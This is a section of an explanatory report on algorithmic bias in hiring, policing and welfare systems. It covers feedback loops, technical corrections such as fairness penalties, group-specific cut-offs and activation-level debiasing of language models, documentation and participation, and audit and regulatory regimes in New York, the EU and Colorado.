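Bommasani and colleagues cite field research on hiring algorithms with mixed results. Work by Bo Cowgill, and by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, suggests that employers who follow an algorithm's recommendations find better applicants or people from less traditional backgrounds. But Moa Bursell and Lambros Roumbanis studied a large company with many sites and found that people who used algorithmic recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people who decided without them. HR Dive, a trade publication, mentions a 2020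 working paper in which MIT researchers found that hiring algorithms could be designed to improve both the diversity and the quality of applicants, though the algorithms employers buy may not be designed that way.

Comparing the results of the experiment by Kline and colleagues with the pymetrics records does not show whether people or software are fairer. Kline and colleagues sent out equally good fictitious résumés and found that 7% of positions discriminated against applicants with distinctively black names. In the pymetrics records, 10.62% of positions had adverse impact on black applicants, but that figure compares real applicants, who may differ in ways that matter for the job. Some of the firms that Kline and colleagues tested may also have used algorithms.

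In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) measured everyday policing by tracking the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Police spent 0.36% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of black residents, so a neighbourhood with 50 points more would get about 18% more police time. The disparity remained after adjusting for density, social and economic status, and crime-driven demand for policing. An algorithm that matched existing patrols would reproduce that disparity, and a trial comparing its patrols with existing ones would find no difference.

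The direction of the effect depends on the procedure a system replaces and on how much staff defer to the system. The field evidence covers few combinations of these two factors.

### How little is known about feedback over time

Jabri's study comes closest to measuring a feedback loop in a deployed system. PredPol estimates the risk of crime in a square at time t as

risk = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

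where μ is the square's long-run rate of crime and the sum runs over past recorded crimes at times tᵢ. Each crime adds to the estimated risk, and its contribution fades at a speed set by ω. The number θ is how many further crimes the model expects one crime to set off. A patrol can therefore raise a square's estimated risk by adding records, or lower it by preventing crime.

Jabri found that serious crime fell where officers went, which would weaken the loop. But reports of gunfire roughly doubled, an increase of about 0.5 per thousand squares per shift, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or residents were readier to call. The software used both these reports and serious crimes to choose later squares, so a department that relied heavily on gunfire reports could send officers back to the same places more and more often. The Oakland simulation had assumed that patrols would raise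 recorded crime by 20%. Jabri's results suggest that a single figure is inadequate, because even the direction of the effect depends on the type of crime.

That evidence covers only one pass through the feedback loop. Jabri did not follow the squares through years of patrols and new predictions to see whether racial disparities grew. The hiring records span four years, but Bommasani and colleagues compared positions with one another rather than successive models for the same job. A loop could arise in hiring if an employer hires mainly people whom the model recommends, because they become the "current employees" from whom pymetrics trains the next model. To detect it, researchers would need to know who was hired, how they performed and when each model was retrained.

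Bana suggests that employers let a random subset of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and see how they do. This would supply some of the outcomes that are normally missing because of selective labels. The pymetrics records contain no such group.

### Who gets to look

Most hiring vendors keep their models and data private, and outsiders can rarely test a product without buying it. Researchers who study one employer cannot see whether the same person was rejected elsewhere. Those who send fictitious applications see the replies but not the algorithm, and those who inspect a model before release do not see what happens when people use it. Bommasani and colleagues could study all of this together only because pymetrics volunteered its records.

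Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with the company gave it 30 days to review a publication and remove confidential information, but no power to veto the findings. The agreement also barred them from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended on December 31, 2025. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the analysis without a new agreement. The team worries that its results may discourage vendors from sharing data again.

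Investigators of other systems have obtained data in less orderly ways. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) describes how reporters followed a link on the Los Angeles police website to unprotected online storage that held PredPol's predictions for dozens of departments. They analysed 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies. The public can no longer open the page. The Markup attributes the shortage of independent studies to companies' refusal to release raw data. Jabri got records from a police department but had to promise not to name it, which makes the results hard for its residents to use.

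Amsterdam was more open, and after a public records request it gave journalists several versions of Smart Check and data on how the system had assessed real applicants. Smart Check's failure is therefore unusually well documented, whereas a vendor would have had no obligation to disclose a similar failure in its product.

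## Proposed remedies and the evidence for them

Amsterdam reweighted its training data, consulted the people affected and ran a pilot, but still produced a system it would not use. Reweighting is a way to correct the model, while other remedies address the decision about what to build or the institutions that build and use a system. Researchers have tested model corrections far more often than these other remedies, partly because such tests need little more than a data set and a computer.

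### Three ways to correct a model

A developer can change the data before training, change what training rewards, or change how the finished scores become decisions.

Developers can change the data by giving some records more weight, as Amsterdam did, by collecting more records from a small group, or by altering features that reveal group membership. They can then train any kind of model on the result.

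The second method adds a fairness constraint or penalty to training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the least error. The developer can instead look for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × gap,

where the gap is a difference between groups, such as the difference in their true positive rates, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to shrink it. Suppose one model has an error rate of 10% and a gap of 20 percentage points, while another has an error rate of 12% and a gap of 5 points. When λ is 0.1, the totals are 12 and 12.5, so training picks the first model. When λ is 0.2, they are 14 and 13, so it picks the second. The developer has to choose λ, and the data cannot make that choice.

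The third method keeps the model unchanged and sets a separate cut-off for each group. In an invented example, an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and a model accurately estimates each applicant's chance of doing the job well.

| Chance of doing the job well | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 100 |
| 60% | 300 | 200 |
| 40% | 200 | 300 |
| 20% | 100 | 400 |

The employer makes the fewest mistakes by selecting everyone whose chance is above 50%. The last column below shows what happens if it lowers the cut-off for group B to 30%.

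| | A, cut-off 50% | B, cut-off 50% | B, cut-off 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 700 | 300 | 600 |
| Suitable people who are selected | 83% | 50% | 80% |
| Unsuitable people who are selected | 50% | 17% | 47% |
| Selected people who are suitable | 71% | 67% | 53% |
| Correct decisions | 70% | 70% | 64% |

The lower cut-off nearly equalises both error rates and raises B's selection rate from 43% of A's to 86%, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Overall accuracy falls from 70% to 67%, because 180 of the 300 extra people selected are unsuitable. The employer also loses predictive parity, as expected from the proofs about unequal base rates.

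This method is often illegal in US hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt (2024) compared corrections across thousands of models trained on tabular data. No method they could evaluate gave a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than training an accurate model and then adjusting its cut-offs for each group. Their comparison used existing records, so it measured error rates rather than what happened to people afterwards.

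### Where corrections fail

Word embeddings, which language software relied on before today's language models, gave an early warning of bias. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Nurse" was closer to "she" than to "he", so researchers found the direction in the numbers that separated male from female words and removed it from words that should be gender-neutral.

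In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg took the 500 words that were most associated with men before this correction and the 500 most associated with women. After the correction, a clustering program with no information about gender still divided them into the original two groups with 92.5% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer close to "she", but it was still close to other words associated with women. The test that developers used no longer detected the bias, but software built on the embedding could still pick it up.

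Later language models have a similar weakness. Bai, Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that models that answer direct questions about stereotypes well can still link names to jobs in a stereotyped way. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, 2025) describes a test in which models picked job applicants for interview. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple tests but failed once the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a requirement to accept only the best 10%. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between races or sexes, with black and female applicants favoured.

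Karvonen and Marks then found the patterns of internal activity that represented race and sex in the models, and neutralised them while the models ran. The differences fell below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. This is better evidence than a passed questionnaire because the researchers tested the correction in the setting where the instructions had failed. But the method requires access to a model's internals, which an employer who rents a model from a large AI company seldom has. Corrections made through training can also be less reliable when a model compares texts side by side, as in the 2026 study of dialect.

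Existing ways of reducing bias can also make models worse at recognising when groups should be treated differently. A doctor, for example, needs to know which diseases are more common in women. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) reported this problem in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, after testing ten models on about 16,000 questions, including many where different treatment is appropriate.

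Even a correction that works may stop working when the population changes. Suppose next year the four bands of group B in the hiring example contain 300, 300, 200 and 200 people, while group A stays the same. With the cut-offs still at 50% and 30%, the employer selects 93% of suitable people in B and 83% in A, so the adjustment now puts A at a disadvantage.

In *Retiring Adult*, Frances Ding, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census data to test models across states and over time. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each improve or worsen. Fairness measures were more stable over time than accuracy, so moving a model to a new place may be riskier than keeping it for another year.

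### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Developers can sometimes reduce a disparity between groups without losing accuracy, because two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and half of each group is suitable. One model selects 60 people from A, of whom 45 are suitable, and 36 from B, of whom 33 are suitable. A second model selects 54 people from A, of whom 42 are suitable, and 46 from B, of whom 38 are suitable. Both models make 40 mistakes, but the ratio of B's selection rate to A's is 0.60 with the first and 0.85 with the second.

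Under US employment law, an employer can already lose a case by refusing a less discriminatory alternative that works equally well. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argue that companies should have to search for such alternatives before using a model, because applicants have neither the data nor the means to do so.

It is harder to define a less discriminatory algorithm. Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, point out that a model can by luck look fairer and equally accurate on past records, then be neither for new applicants. They conclude that the legal test cannot be purely numerical and must include a judgement of what is reasonable. The online lender Upstart ran into this difficulty. Relman Colfax, a law firm that monitored its lending model, finished its work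 in 2024 without reaching agreement with the company on whether a less discriminatory model was accurate enough to adopt.

This kind of search usually keeps the target fixed, so it would miss alternatives like the new label in the health-cost case.

### Documents, participation and refusal

Documentation is meant to make such choices visible. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets", which record why and how a data set was collected and what it leaves out. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards", which report a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. In a small experiment, Karen Boyd (2021) gave engineers a problematic data set and found that those who also received a datasheet were more likely to notice ethical problems. But Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing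 models, and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among those least often filled in. Neither study measured whether documentation reduced disparities among people subject to a model's decisions.

Participation gives some of those people a say in the design. *WeBuildAI* (Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a Pittsburgh charity that delivers donated food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each built a model of how they would share out donations, and the system counted each model's output as a vote on where a delivery should go. In tests, the combined system gave more to poorer areas than the charity's staff had, and participants thought the process was fairer.

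That is encouraging, but everyone involved wanted to feed people. A lender and the applicants it refuses have opposing interests, and the lender can usually ignore advice it dislikes. Mona Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that a company can use consultation to gain approval without sharing any power.

People who doubt that any version of a system would be acceptable argue against building it. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The EU's AI Act forbids predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. A ban prevents any harm the software would have added, and it doesn't require agreement on a fairness measure. Its effect on residents depends on how officials make decisions afterwards, since ordinary hot-spot maps also produced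 racial gaps in the Baltimore simulation. To evaluate a ban properly, researchers would have to compare patrols and arrests in similar cities with and without one.

### Can audits change what companies do?

Publicity can sometimes push companies to reduce bias in their products. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. It made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested new versions about a year later. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports that each company's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The researchers had no earlier results for those two companies, so the comparison only suggests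 that being named made the difference.

New York City tried to make audits routine with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have each tool independently audited every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the four-fifths rule, but the law does not require employers to improve the ratio, however low it is.

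For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. The others did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if an employer relies on a hiring tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of staff. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two of them could use the same model and only one would have to publish an audit.

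They also have a reason to stay silent. The penalty for a violation is $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most about $547,500 a year, while a published disparity could lead to a discrimination case that costs much more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. In the earlier, smaller collection, 96% of ratios were above 0.8, but that figure counts individual ratios, and each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is low.

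The law allows an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real records, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Other audits pooled records from several employers, so a reader could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. For tools that give a score, the law requires auditors to report the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could therefore have a large disparity that the audit does not measure.

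Missing information was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If m people have not stated their group, the true selection rate of any one group lies between

selected / (applicants + m) and (selected + m) / (applicants + m),

where "selected" and "applicants" count only people known to belong to the group. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, a ratio of exactly 0.8, and another 25 applicants did not state their sex. If all 25 were women who failed, the women's rate would be 32% and the ratio 0.64. If all 25 were women who advanced, the rate would be 52% and the ratio 1.04.

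With assumptions this extreme, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The figure drops to 28% under the more realistic assumption that people who gave no information resembled those who did, but that still leaves many results in doubt.

Some of this follows from how the law works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city lets auditors decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who conduct these audits, argues that a purely mathematical view of bias cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. It says a rigorous calculation of the ratios first requires a review of the company's governance and risk assessment.

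Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that city officials found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. The city received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting writes that the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations and that employers should prepare for stronger enforcement, though DCI sells bias audits and has an interest in employers believing this.

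### The European Union's rules on data and feedback

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how developers build a system as well as what they publish about it. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing.

Article 10 covers data. The amended text, which the European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces, requires developers to address their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A company that used medical costs as a label for illness would therefore have to state its assumption that costs reflect illness. Developers must also examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and take appropriate measures against them. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a limit on disparities, so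 a developer could comply and still have to choose between equal error rates and predictive parity.

Article 15 explicitly addresses feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This rule seems clearly to cover policing software that recalculates its settings every morning. A lender that retrains its model once a year might argue that the rule does not apply because each version is a finished product, although it would still have to examine the new training data under Article 10. The rule also does not obviously cover an unchanging model that causes the defaults it predicts by raising people's interest rates.

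Most of these duties do not apply yet. The rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and lending were due to start on August 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

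The high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

The same regulation removes one obstacle to measuring bias. Developers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to organisations that use such systems and to developers and users of other AI. They may use sensitive data only when other data would not work, and must restrict access to it and delete it afterwards. This could help with the missing information that weakened New York's audits, but Article 4a does not oblige the newly included organisations to look for bias.

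### Colorado's new law and the federal retreat

In 2024 Colorado passed the broadest US state law on algorithmic discrimination. It required developers of high-risk AI, and companies that used it, to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Companies that used the AI also had to assess its impact every year. The law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but never did. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and the state replaced the law on May 14.

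The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists what companies must do instead from January 1, 2027. Developers must document a system's intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Companies that use a system to influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or housing must tell people about it. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, they must also explain the system's role to the person concerned, who can correct false personal data and request a human review.

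These rights help a person whose file contains a mistake. They do less to address a disparity between groups, because each person sees only their own case and the file may be accurate. Human review is also an uncertain safeguard, because participants in the résumé experiment often followed a biased system.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the new law's start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). LawFuel reported that the court's pause on enforcement covers the new law too, and lasts until two weeks after a ruling on a request that xAI had not yet filed.

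Federal agencies have further cut back on disparate-impact cases, which challenge practices that disadvantage a group and do not require proof of intent. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to give these cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close, by the end of September, pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

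This matters for machine learning because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let a claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide, alleging that Workday's hiring software discriminated by age. But private plaintiffs need evidence about thousands of other applicants, and a federal investigator can demand those records before anyone files a lawsuit.

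### What each side says about the other's remedies

Many people who favour the social-conditions reading fear that a technical correction will make a harmful system respectable. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes et al., 2019) makes this point through satire, describing an algorithm that selects old people to be ground into food. The developers find that it treats groups unequally, so they improve the data, publish explanations and let the victims appeal. The system then meets common standards of fairness, accountability and transparency but still kills people. In a milder, real example from New York's audits, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

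People who prefer technical remedies reply that structural reform is slow and that systems make decisions about people in the meantime. A sick patient whom the health-cost algorithm ranks too low needs a place in the programme this year, and the manufacturer could change the label it predicts long before poorer patients had equal access to doctors. Reforms can also stall or shrink, as Colorado's did. They argue that refusing a partial repair because it leaves the larger injustice in place harms current applicants and patients for the sake of a reform that may never come.

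Rules for institutions need testing as much as models do. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The laws were meant partly to help black men find work. Among employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. The most likely explanation is that once employers couldn't ask about criminal records, they used race to guess who had one.
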